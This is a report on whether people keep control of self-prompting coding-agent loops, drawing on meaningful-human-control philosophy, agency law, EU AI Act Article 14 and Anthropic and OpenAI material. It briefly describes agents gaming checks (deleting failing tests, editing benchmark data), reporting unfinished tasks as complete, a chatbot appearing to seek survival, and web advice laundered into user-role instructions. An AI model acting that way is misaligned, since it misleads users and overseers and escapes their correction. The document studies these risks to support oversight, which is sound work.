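A user who reads and approves a goal that Codex drafted does something similar on a small scale. In both cases, someone entitled to give the instruction has seen the words and accepted them. No such person has approved the reason an evaluator writes at turn 30 of an overnight run, so any authority it has must come from the goal it serves.

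### How text loses its source

Ranking instructions by source works only if the model can still identify the source. In a long run, the model rewrites text into plans, notes and summaries, and each rewrite can drop the information about where an idea came from.

An agent can pick up a harmful instruction without anyone intending harm. Suppose a user gives an agent the goal of upgrading a project's database library, and the agent looks up how to do it. A web page recommends deleting the old configuration files first. That was good advice for the page's author, but the user's project still needs those files.

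An agent might read a page that recommends deleting old configuration files before an upgrade. The page arrives as a tool result, so its recommendation has no authority. The agent then writes "delete the old configuration files, then upgrade" in its plan. In the next session, the user's prompt tells the agent to open the plan, where the deletion looks like an agreed task. An evaluator that sees the plan in the conversation may write that the old files still need deleting, and the harness may insert this comment in the user's role. The advice would then have moved from the lowest rank to the user's rank, although no person agreed to it.

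Each of these steps is reasonable on its own. The mistake was writing the plan without noting that the idea came from a web page and that nobody had checked it against this project.

Compaction can also obscure which instructions came from the user within a single session. A summary might list "delete the old files" beside "keep all tests passing" as remaining work, although the user required only the second. Once the harness has replaced the original messages with the summary, the agent can't check which one the user required.

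OpenAI suggests that the model judge a file partly by its location and how much the user probably knows about it. An AGENTS.md file in the current folder is likely to be more trustworthy than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust. This guidance is sensible when people write AGENTS.md, but in some loops the agent also adds to the file, perhaps with something it read on a web page. The file's location is then weak evidence that a person has read it.

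When the source of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards asking the user before it takes any potentially harmful action. This works well if someone is there to answer. In an unattended run, either the work waits until someone returns or the model may act on its best guess. OpenAI allows best guesses in some cases, provided that the model states the assumption prominently in its final answer, but the model may already have deleted files by then.

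Some precautions help even when the source has been lost. OpenAI wants the model to prefer actions that it can easily reverse, and suggests making a backup before any irreversible step. An agent that copied the configuration files before deleting them could recover from the bad advice without knowing where it came from. Keeping the source in the plan would be better still. If the plan said "a web page recommends deleting the old files; not checked for this project", the next session could treat the advice as a suggestion.

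### What a log would have to record

Because a message's role doesn't identify its author, a log would have to record separately who wrote the words, where the idea came from, and what a person did before the instruction took effect. The table applies these distinctions to an invented version of the library upgrade in which the user also protects the payments folder.

| Instruction | Role the model sees | Who wrote it | Where the idea came from | What a person did first |
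|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the library and keep all tests passing | User | The agent, as a draft goal | The user's request | Edited and approved the draft |
| Leave the payments folder alone | User | The user | The user | Typed it |
| Delete the old configuration files first | Tool, from the plan file | The agent, in turn 3 | A web page | Nothing |
| The old configuration files are still there | User | The evaluator, after turn 4 | The agent's plan | Nothing |

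Counting the instructions by role is misleading, because three of the four have the user role but the user typed only one. Counting by author is also misleading, because it groups the approved goal with the advice from the web page. The last column separates these two, if its entry reflects what happened. An approval click would justify "approved", but it wouldn't prove that the person had read the draft.

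Software can use Tencent's `isMeta` flag to separate the harness's user messages from those a person typed. The flag alone doesn't distinguish an evaluator's reason from the fallback feedback that a programmer wrote, so the log would also need to record which model or template produced each message. It would need to link each plan entry to the page or file it came from, and keep that link when the agent copies the entry elsewhere.

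The log should also preserve exactly what the model received at each call. OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of system messages, or know which parts of a long conversation the model can still see. If compaction removed the user's restriction on the payments folder before turn 20, a complete transcript would still show it at the top, and a reader would wrongly assume that the agent could still see it. The log would have to keep each summary alongside the messages it replaced.

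OpenAI recommends a structured record of what the user has authorised, to be used for validation, enforcement and auditing. Its fields cover the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and any further limits. The record doesn't identify who wrote each instruction, but a reader could compare it with the instruction log to find where a model-written task exceeded what the user had allowed.

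Some of OpenAI's models reason in hidden messages that users and developers can see only as summaries, if at all. A user's log could therefore show that an agent deleted files after receiving an evaluator's comment, but might not show whether the agent had mistaken that comment for the user's request.

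## What does it take for a person to control work they do not direct step by step?

People control a great deal of work without writing the instructions for it. A car owner who has the brakes repaired doesn't tell the mechanic which socket to use. A manager can give a capable employee a goal and some limits, leave them alone for a month and assess the result afterwards. If control required dictating each step, people would lose control of any work they delegated. A log of who wrote every instruction therefore wouldn't be enough to determine whether a person controlled an agent's run.

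Some delegation amounts to giving up control, though, so we need a standard for telling when it does. Philosophers have proposed a standard for weapons that choose their own targets, the law has one for people who act on behalf of others, and the European Union has written one for AI systems that could endanger health, safety or rights.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand classifies a system by the person's position. With a human in the loop, the system can't act until a person does something, such as approving a command. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in.

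Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on the decision in question and on whether they are watching. A Claude Code user who sets a goal in manual mode is in the loop for tool calls that need permission, but the harness starts the next turn without their approval. In auto mode, a user who watches the run is on the loop. If they go to bed, they are out of the loop, even though no setting has changed.

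The labels also reveal little about the quality of the person's involvement. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), describes several ways someone can be in the loop without being in control. The person may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. They may have too little information or too few options, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Or they may have enough of both but be unable to respond well because they are under pressure or misjudge what the machine can do.

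Conversely, a person may have control from outside the loop, and scholars of autonomous weapons disagree about when. Peter Asaro and others hold that an operator must make a decision close in time to each attack. Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control without anyone involved at the attack stage, provided that they followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control something from a distance and in advance, but they don't agree that following today's procedures is enough, because a general could follow them all and still misjudge the weapon. Before launch, the general would have to judge whether it can obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether the staff could shut it down at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

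A newer label, "human over the loop", covers people who set a system's goals and constraints. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) traces the label to recent classifications of human involvement and points out that these name the role without explaining what a person must do to fill it properly. For someone who types a goal and leaves, the label is more accurate than the older ones, but it applies equally to careful and careless users.

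### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it gained wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on work in the philosophy of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe fear of open spaces can stop someone's behaviour from responding to a reason they recognise. They may see a person in the street who needs help and accept that they ought to go out, but still be unable to.

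Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the "mechanism" include machines, which gives them two conditions. Both are necessary.

The first condition is tracking: the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, the behaviour would have to change to match. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed this condition. It did well, but it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures instead of the animals, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

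A coding agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a user wants a working checkout and sets the goal of getting all the tests to pass. One agent repairs the code, another deletes the failing tests, and both finish with no failing tests. Only the first agent tracks the user's reason, because it would keep working if the code were still broken, while the second would report success.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who can't drive safely when the crash happens but is responsible for it because they chose to drink earlier.

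The same person has to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it, but it is outside meaningful human control because no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The company that builds a harness and the developer who leaves it running overnight could divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way.

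A person can have control in this sense and still cause a bad outcome. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know can't operate within the laws of war satisfies both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and it seems right, since the commander's control is part of what makes them guilty.

A bigger difficulty is that tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count, which may be those of a user, a designer or a legislator. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a later treatment of the same two conditions, emphasizes indirect control. It describes tracking as uncovering the human will behind a system, which need not take the form of direct human action. If any human will is enough, almost every loop passes, because somebody built it for a reason. To judge a particular run, one has to name the person whose reasons it should follow.

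Herman Veluwenkamp raised a related objection in 2022. He argued that a system should track the reasons that really count for or against an action, regardless of what moves its user. But on some moral theories those reasons are the same for everyone. A system that tracked them perfectly wouldn't be responding to anyone in particular, so tracking couldn't show who was responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons belong to roles. A professor has a reason to make time for her own students that a stranger doesn't have, and an agent that acts for her should respond to it. They concede that this limits their account to cases where someone occupies such a role.

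### Control set in advance

Baum and colleagues developed that reply while applying tracking and tracing to AI agents. In their invented running example, a professor who leads a research group has an agent that handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approved every item, she might as well do the work herself. So the agent declines meetings for her, each time with a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, most of the declined requests turn out to be from students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would reject that pattern as soon as she saw it, even though she could have approved each refusal when looking at it separately.

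The example depends on a distinction Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew in 2020 between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons bear closely on a single act, such as a full calendar as a reason to decline a meeting. Distal reasons are the plans, values and commitments behind many acts, such as the professor's commitment to her students. An agent can respond to proximal reasons at every step and still fail to respond to distal ones over the whole run. Approving commands one at a time is therefore a poor check on a long run, even if the person reads every command.

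They propose that the person write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It covers the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations that should guide unclear cases, and the conditions for handing a decision back to a person. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda where the results show she left something out. The agenda counts as control only if changing it changes the agent's behaviour and a human can carry out the inspection. A system that produces a million justifications would fail because nobody could read them, even if every one were correct.

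They also raise the obvious objection that an agenda and a file of inspection records could give the appearance of control when there is none. They answer that the requirements make a sham easier to identify, but admit that none of the requirements prevents one. This answer is fair but limited, because someone still has to check the agenda and the records.

Their treatment of responsibility is more contentious. They hold that the person who deploys an agent must answer for harms within their role, even if they did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen the harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker had objected to views of this kind, arguing that people can't answer for a harm if the situation gave them no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions. That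 earlier opportunity may well justify demanding an explanation from the deployer, but it doesn't show that the deployer controlled the harm. A standard for control must do more than identify someone who owes an explanation.

Baum and colleagues don't claim that present agents meet their requirements. They cite a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira and others that catalogued eleven kinds of failure in deployed agents, including reporting a task complete when it wasn't. They conclude that people should wait to deploy a high-risk agent if effective oversight of it depends on requirements that nobody can yet meet. Their account also covers only a single person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out agents that negotiate with each other and oversight shared by several people, so it would need to be extended to cover a large team of planner and worker agents.

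### Authority to act for someone else

The law of agency is a much older set of rules for delegated work. It defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules in a form that courts often adopt.

An agent has actual authority for an act if, based on what the principal has communicated, the agent reasonably believes when acting that the principal wants it done. A clear instruction given on Monday may therefore not cover what the agent does on Friday. If circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree, the authority ends even if nobody withdraws it. The principal can also withdraw it at any time, but the withdrawal takes effect only once the agent has notice of it.

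An agent's authority extends to steps that the principal never mentioned. Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials, gives the example of a brake repair. If I ask you to repair my brakes, I don't need to authorise you to turn a half-inch socket anticlockwise, but it would be absurd to treat my request as permission to open a research laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering the parts lies between these two, and most delegated work consists of similar steps, which the principal implies but doesn't list.

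In agency law, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The subagent is also an agent of the original principal, so it has its own duty to stay within its authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The American Law Institute defines it as an affirmation that gives a past act the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Institute's Restatement, calls the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory in her paper *Ratification*. Courts don't readily infer ratification. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, the principal must have made "a conscious and affirmative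 decision" with full knowledge of all the relevant events. A user who accepts the result of an overnight run without finding out what the agent did would fall well short of that standard.

Even well-informed ratification changes only the legal effect of an act. If an agent deletes files on Tuesday and the owner approves on Wednesday, the owner has adopted the deletion as their own act but didn't control it when it happened. People can also be liable for acts they don't control. An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, including those the employer had no chance to prevent.

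One objection to applying agency law to AI is that, according to Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on the subject, a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's definition also excludes programs, because it requires two persons who both consent. AI companies are borrowing the legal term when they refer to a model's "principals", and typing a prompt doesn't give a user a principal's legal position.

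The legal rules are still a useful comparison because courts have repeatedly had to decide how much one person's instruction authorizes. One rule needs adapting because it depends on what the agent "reasonably believes," and an AI agent may not have beliefs. A workable substitute is to ask whether a reasonable person, given the same messages and results as the agent, would think the user wanted the step.

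The comparison between an AI agent and a human subordinate is also limited. As Baum and colleagues point out, a manager relies on a subordinate's training and unwritten knowledge of the organisation, and can ask whether the subordinate understands why something matters. A good answer from an AI agent does not guarantee that it will act accordingly later. The user has to spell out much that a manager can leave unsaid.

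### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bases control on what the overseer is able to do. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. How strong these measures must be depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

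A stop button alone doesn't ensure that an agent stops in a "safe state." If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, a user who interrupts it halfway may leave some records in neither.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. The law requires more when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work.

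These duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, which an amending law postponed days beforehand. In general, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly.

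A coding agent that speeds up a shop's checkout isn't doing any of the listed work, so Article 14 can serve as a model for judging most of today's loops but doesn't govern them. Ranking job applicants is listed work, and a company can't necessarily keep an agent that does it out of the high-risk class by having a manager sign off on each hire. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidance looks at how much the system actually influences the decision.

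A speaker quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once someone is looking over the output. Article 14 leaves room for that mistake. It requires that people be able to monitor and override the system, but they may never do so, and people who know about automation bias can still be subject to it.

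Baum and colleagues worry instead that stepping in during a run comes too late or too often to work with agents. They argue that control set in advance is compatible with Article 14, because their requirements for an agenda match the abilities the article lists. A person who can check a run against the agenda can monitor for "unexpected performance", which with an agent may be a pattern across the whole run. If that person can also revise the agenda, and the agenda requires the agent to hand back control under set conditions, they are better able to override or stop the agent during use. Baum and colleagues leave some legal questions open. For example, a company that writes a detailed agenda for an agent it bought might, on one reading of the Act, have modified the agent enough to take on a provider's duties.

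### Five tests

The three accounts overlap enough for this report to combine them into five tests for delegated work. None of the sources presents the tests in this form.

| Test | Definition | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A person set the aim of the work, or knowingly adopted it. | The principal's instructions in agency law |
| Responsiveness | The steps stay responsive to that aim, so that they would change if the person's reasons or the relevant facts changed. | Tracking; the end of authority when circumstances change |
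| Knowledge | The person can find out what is being done and understand it well enough to judge it. | Article 14; the knowledge that ratification requires |
| Intervention | The person can stop, correct or reverse the work before it does harm. | Article 14; the principal's right to withdraw authority |
| Responsibility | An identifiable person understands the system and accepts that others may hold them to account for its effects. | Tracing |

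An ordinary brake repair passes all five tests. The owner asked for safe brakes, so a good mechanic who found a cracked brake line would change the plan. The owner can phone to ask what the garage is doing and can stop the work before driving away. The mechanic understands the repair and expects to be held responsible for it. None of this requires the owner to know how to repair brakes.

The tests are separate because work can pass one and fail another. The professor's agent had a human aim and a responsible owner, but it stopped responding to one of her commitments. A night watchman who has a stop button but can't see the machine is able to intervene but doesn't know when he should. The person who can intervene needs to know what is happening, or hear from someone who does in time to act.

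People usually rely on records to learn what happened when nobody was watching, but a model may write those records too. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies tracking and tracing to research papers written with language models, and proposes detailed records so that readers can trace a text to a person who understood and endorsed it. Keeping these records by hand proved too much work, so models compiled them from raw notes under the author's direction. Readers must then rely on a model's account as evidence of human control, unless they can also see the notes.

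How much a person needs to know and intervene depends on the harm a run could do, as Article 14 also allows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that if a self-driving car can't yet deal safely with cyclists, designers can keep it under control by changing its surroundings, for example with separate lanes. Software offers the same option. If an agent works overnight on a copy of a project, and nothing reaches the original until a person has reviewed it, that person can still intervene in the morning before any harm is done. But if the agent can write to the live customer database, one command could do the damage while its owner sleeps, and a stop button on the owner's phone wouldn't help.

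Someone who shares Asaro's view of weapons would also want a human decision at the time of each of the gravest acts. The intervention test sometimes leads to the same demand. When an act does immediate harm that nobody can reverse, a person can intervene only beforehand, so the system has to wait for an answer. Neither the test nor the wait can guarantee that the person thinks about the question rather than just clicking.

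## Does one human prompt cover everything the model then tells itself to do?

One reassuring argument about AI safety starts from the fact that a language model computes nothing until a program calls it:

1. AI systems act only when something prompts them.
2. People write the prompts.
3. Therefore, people control when AI systems act and what they work towards.

In a self-prompting loop, the second premise can be false even though the first premise is true. In the checkout example, every turn began with a prompt, but the user wrote only the first prompt.

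The natural fix is to weaken the second premise to "a person wrote the first prompt". The conclusion then follows only if we add another premise, that whoever writes the first prompt also controls the work that follows. Most disagreements about loops are about whether that added premise is true.

Even the weaker version can fail. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, includes a goal that Codex wrote from an earlier prompt. The goal requires the agent to reject bugs that require privileged access to exploit, check for duplicate reports, produce a safe demonstration and stop after finding one valid critical issue. A person started the process, but the model worded the instructions that governed the search.

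### Versions of the argument in print

The three-line argument is a reconstruction. None of the writers below puts it in quite that form, though each defends something close to it.

A column in China Daily (2026) comes closest to the first premise. It complains that people who expect a catastrophe don't seem to understand language models, which learn what words are likely to follow a given sequence, such as a prompt. That is a fair description of how a model produces text, but a harness can supply the next sequence just as a person can, and if the model outputs a tool call, the harness will run it.

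A study Harish Tayyar Madabushi co-authored at the universities of Bath and Darmstadt found that ChatGPT can't acquire new skills independently of humans. According to GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?*, the researchers concluded that AI poses no existential risk. Their argument is about what a model can learn rather than who sets it to work, which is the subject of the argument from prompting. A model in a loop can do a lot of good or harm without learning anything new, by using the same skills four hundred times.

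A post in Communications of the ACM argues that a dangerous system would have to break its goal into subgoals and know when it had achieved each one. To know that, it would have to tell true statements from false ones, which the post says language models can't do. Even if this is true of a model on its own, a harness can run a test and return the result. In the checkout example, the benchmark measured whether the agent had reached 120 milliseconds, so the agent didn't have to judge that itself.

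The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton takes the opposite side in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The article examines a story Hinton had told about a chatbot that seemed to want to survive, and points out that the chatbot had instructions to pursue its goal at all costs. Hinton replies that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Both points may be right, since people can supply a goal and the model can add a subgoal that nobody mentioned. Loops do this constantly in less dramatic ways, as when the checkout agent added a cache without being told to.

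### Later prompts as a way of carrying out the first

One defence of the missing premise is that the later prompts add nothing to the first one. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the text of a goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, and that Codex uses it to decide what to do next. Another OpenAI guide emphasises the "contract", advising that Codex should know what "done" means before it starts. On this view, the user has already made the decision that matters, and the model's plans and notes are only the means of carrying it out.

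The Chinese technology writer Chi Jianqiang makes a similar point in Huxiu's *Claude Code之父说的“Loop 工程”到底是怎么回事？* (2026). He writes that prompts haven't gone away, because they are inside the loop. He thinks the press misread Boris Cherny's remark about writing loops, and that the remark mainly promoted a product feature.

His example is a loop that maintains a proposed code change. Every 20 minutes, the agent checks the automated tests and the reviewers' comments. If a test job has failed, the agent reads the last 200 lines of its log and identifies the type of fault. It repairs the fault in a separate copy of the project, changing as little as possible and leaving unrelated code alone. Then it reruns the checks and records what it changed, how it verified the change and whether a person should look at it. If three rounds in a row fail for the same reason, the loop stops and hands the work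 back to a person.

An agent could follow these instructions for forty rounds and write pages of notes to itself, but it would be odd to say the notes were directing the work, because the person has specified the method, the limits and when to give up.

Most goals leave much more to the agent. OpenAI's longest example is a goal to reproduce the finance paper *Deep Hedging*, which tests whether neural networks can learn to offset the risk of financial contracts. The user asks Codex to attempt every headline result and to finish with a report that separates what it reproduced from what it only approximated or couldn't do. The paper didn't come with the original training data or saved networks, so Codex trained replacements for some experiments and marked exact reproduction as blocked. The user's wording clearly shaped the report, and OpenAI credits the goal with keeping it honest. But in a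 sample entry from such a report, one result has the status "close approximate reproduction", and the goal doesn't define how close a result must be to get that status.

Someone who tells a colleague to "use your judgement" permits a wide range of decisions without making any of them, and a user can permit an agent's steps in the same way. Every instruction leaves gaps, and a person who gives one arguably accepts whatever reasonable steps it implies, as a car owner does when asking for a brake repair. This is a good reply to the charge that the agent exceeded its authority, but it shows only that the user permitted the steps, not that the user decided on them.

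### Is the model like a compiler or an employee?

People who think one prompt covers everything the model then tells itself to do can compare the model to a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. A single line of code can become dozens of instructions that the programmer never reads, yet people still consider the programmer to be in control of the project.

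The same compiler, given the same source code and settings, should produce a program that does the same thing every time. But Codex might add a cache in one run and redesign the database queries in another, even when both runs start with the same latency goal.

A developer can remove most of the variation between runs by making the model choose its most likely token every time, but the user still couldn't work out from the goal what the agent was going to do. Nothing defines "reduce latency" the way a programming language defines what each line of code means. A programmer can predict what a compiled program will do because the compiler has to respect those definitions, even when it rearranges the work.

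Compilers and agents also treat missing information differently. If a programmer forgets to define something the program needs, the compiler normally stops with an error, and the programmer decides what to do. An agent, as Osmani puts it, "will fill any hole in your intent with a confident guess". The rough equivalent in programming is C's undefined behaviour, where the language lets the compiler produce anything. These cases are a notorious source of bugs, but similar gaps are normal for an agent working from a short goal.

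An employee is a closer match, because employees also interpret vague requests and write their own to-do lists. But control over an employee depends on what happens after the initial instruction. The manager asks how the work is going, and the employee can raise a problem or refuse. Employees also know they may have to explain their decisions and could lose their jobs over them, which gives them a reason to be careful when no one is watching.

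The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* notes in a footnote that AI systems can't enter into binding contracts. OpenAI's "completion contract" is therefore a specification, and a user whose agent breaks it has no claim against the agent.

The user or the company that built the harness could accept responsibility instead, which is what the test of responsibility requires. But then a person answers for the agent's choices, which is a weaker position than having an employee who answers for their own. The comparison with employment also suggests that people keep control of delegated work mainly by supervising it, so it supports a defence of loops based on supervision rather than the one it was meant to support.

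### Control through the design of the loop

Cherny, Steinberger and Osmani say a person controls the agent through the design of the loop. Osmani sums this up as "the leverage point moved". Someone who designs a loop affects every turn it runs, including those on tasks that don't exist yet, rather than the single turn a typed prompt affects.

In Osmani's account, the designer's decisions include what the loop looks at each morning, which outside tools it can reach and which agent checks another's work. The designer can also write down a project's conventions in files called skills, including warnings not to do something a certain way because of a past incident. The agent reads those files on each run instead of guessing.

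Parts of a design can be more dependable than any prompt. Osmani gives each agent a separate working copy of the project, so agents can't overwrite each other's files even if one misunderstands its instructions.

However, a design mostly determines what kinds of things can happen and leaves particular decisions to the agents. Osmani's morning loop sends an agent to fix each finding worth the effort. He built the loop, but he doesn't decide each morning which findings are worth fixing.

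The person who relies on a loop may not have designed it. A user who types a sentence after `/goal` is using a continuation template or an evaluator that OpenAI or Anthropic built, and may never have read how it works. If control has moved to the loop's design, some of it has moved to those companies. Cherny is unusual because he designs his own loops and also heads the team that makes the tool.

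Osmani worries that when a loop runs well, its designer may be tempted over time to stop having an opinion and accept whatever comes back, which he calls "cognitive surrender". The faster the loop produces code, the wider the gap between what the project contains and what its owner understands.

The best reply is that a designer can keep improving the loop. Huntley did this by watching the output and adding a sentence to his prompt for each bad habit he noticed. A designer who no longer watches has set the loop's rules once and has no good way to find out which of them were wrong. Osmani accepts this and tells readers to treat "done" as a claim rather than a proof, and that verifying the work is still their job.

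### Control as the ability to intervene

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving every action. This standard doesn't depend on who wrote the prompts. The company found that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through without confirming them but also interrupted the agent more often. It interprets this as a change in how people supervise, and warns that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

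If a person can stop an agent before it does harm, it matters less whether a template, an evaluator or the agent itself wrote the instruction at turn 12. But it is hard to know when to step in. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied human oversight of agents in a computational biology laboratory. They point out that a user who gives an agent goals also gives it room to decide how to pursue them, and that a small mistake can spread quickly when an agent acts across many systems. Their components of effective oversight include sufficient observation and adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do. Of the three practices they examine, only real-time monitoring and steering could change a run before it ends, because the third is an audit afterwards.

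The user in the checkout example could have stopped the run at any time. But they would have needed to see the proposal to delay the receipt email before the next turn began, and they had no particular reason to look.

Anthropic's evidence on interruptions is also a poor guide to unattended loops, because it comes from interactive Claude Code sessions, where a user was present for at least part of the work. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and compare results before releasing them, and that experienced users may interrupt more often just because they take on harder tasks.

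An agent can stop and ask even when nobody is watching. Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened on complex tasks. Anthropic therefore describes an agent's autonomy as produced jointly by the model, the user and the product. This is probably accurate, but it means a person's chance to intervene depends partly on whether the model recognises that it should stop. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

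Making the harness wait before the riskiest actions avoids relying on that judgement. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions those are, so the ability to intervene still depends partly on how the loop is designed.

### What a short goal leaves open

One argument that the first prompt doesn't cover the rest is that it leaves too much out. OpenAI gives a short and a fuller version of its latency goal. The short version, which has only the target and the correctness tests, is in OpenAI's words "workable but still fairly thin". The fuller version adds a verification method, limits on what Codex may use, a rule for recording each attempt and a condition for stopping if it gets stuck. The table shows who makes certain choices under each version, unless a test or project file already determines them.

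| Choice | Short goal | Fuller goal |
|---|---|---|
| Which measurement counts as proof | The agent | The user, who names the checkout benchmark |
| Which parts of the system to use | The agent | The user, who names the checkout service, the benchmark's data and related tests |
| When to give up | The agent, guided by OpenAI's template | The user, who sets a condition that the agent applies |
| What to try next | The agent | The agent, which must record its choice |
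| How out of date a displayed price may be | The agent | The agent |
| Whether the receipt can go out after the response | The agent | The agent |
| Whether the slowest 5 per cent of requests may get slower | The agent | The agent |
| How much harder the code may become to maintain | The agent | The agent |

The entry about the slowest requests follows from the p95 measure, since an agent could meet the target while those requests took much longer than before. The fuller goal may even add a loophole. It allows Codex to "use" the benchmark's data, presumably to run the benchmark, but an agent that read this as permission to edit the data could make the sample baskets smaller and record a faster time.

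The agent's early choices also shape its later ones. Once it has written that the next experiment is to cache prices, it spends the following turn working out how to build the cache and the one after that repairing it. The user's goal is in every continuation prompt, but that doesn't lead the agent to reconsider whether to have a cache.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue more broadly that people give up control as agents become more autonomous. They divide systems into five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and a human is fully in control. At the second, the model chooses between paths in a program. At the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs. The fourth is a multi-step agent, which they illustrate with a two-line loop that executes the next step as long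 as the model decides to continue. At this level, people determine which functions exist, and the system determines which ones to run, when and how. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and they list only the system as in control.

They oppose only the fifth level, and think that semi-autonomous systems with some human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks. But it isn't clear whether coding agents belong at the fifth level. Codex and Claude Code routinely write and run new code, which would put them there even if a person typed every prompt. Elsewhere, the paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a restricted copy of a project. Both definitions depend on what code an agent can run, not on who wrote its latest instruction.

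The paper therefore only indirectly supports the claim that a loop's user has lost control. Its evidence is a review of research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and it doesn't compare how often different kinds of agent cause harm. One of its arguments does apply closely to loops: actions that seem safe separately can combine in harmful ways, much as the refusals by the professor's agent did.

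Mitchell and colleagues also report the case for full autonomy. Some researchers think it would help people understand human intelligence or compensate for human error, and supporters of artificial general intelligence expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over systems that advanced. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Those people could check the result and refuse to act on it even though they hadn't directed the computers' work, and that ability is close to what Anthropic means by control.

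Every instruction leaves gaps, so a long list of choices left to the agent doesn't by itself show that it has taken control. A fairer count would include only the choices the user would have had an opinion about. Few people care what the agent names a variable, but a shop owner might care a lot if customers see an old price.

On that measure, the answer differs from run to run. Chi's instructions for looking after a code change leave few important choices to the agent, so a flat "no" is too strong. It is about right for "Improve performance", OpenAI's example of a weak goal, which leaves nearly all the important choices to the agent.

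### The Copyright Office's finding on prompts

In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office took a position on a similar-sounding question. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over an AI system's output to count as its authors. According to the Library of Congress' *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the Office received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, and about half dealt with whether copyright could protect AI outputs.

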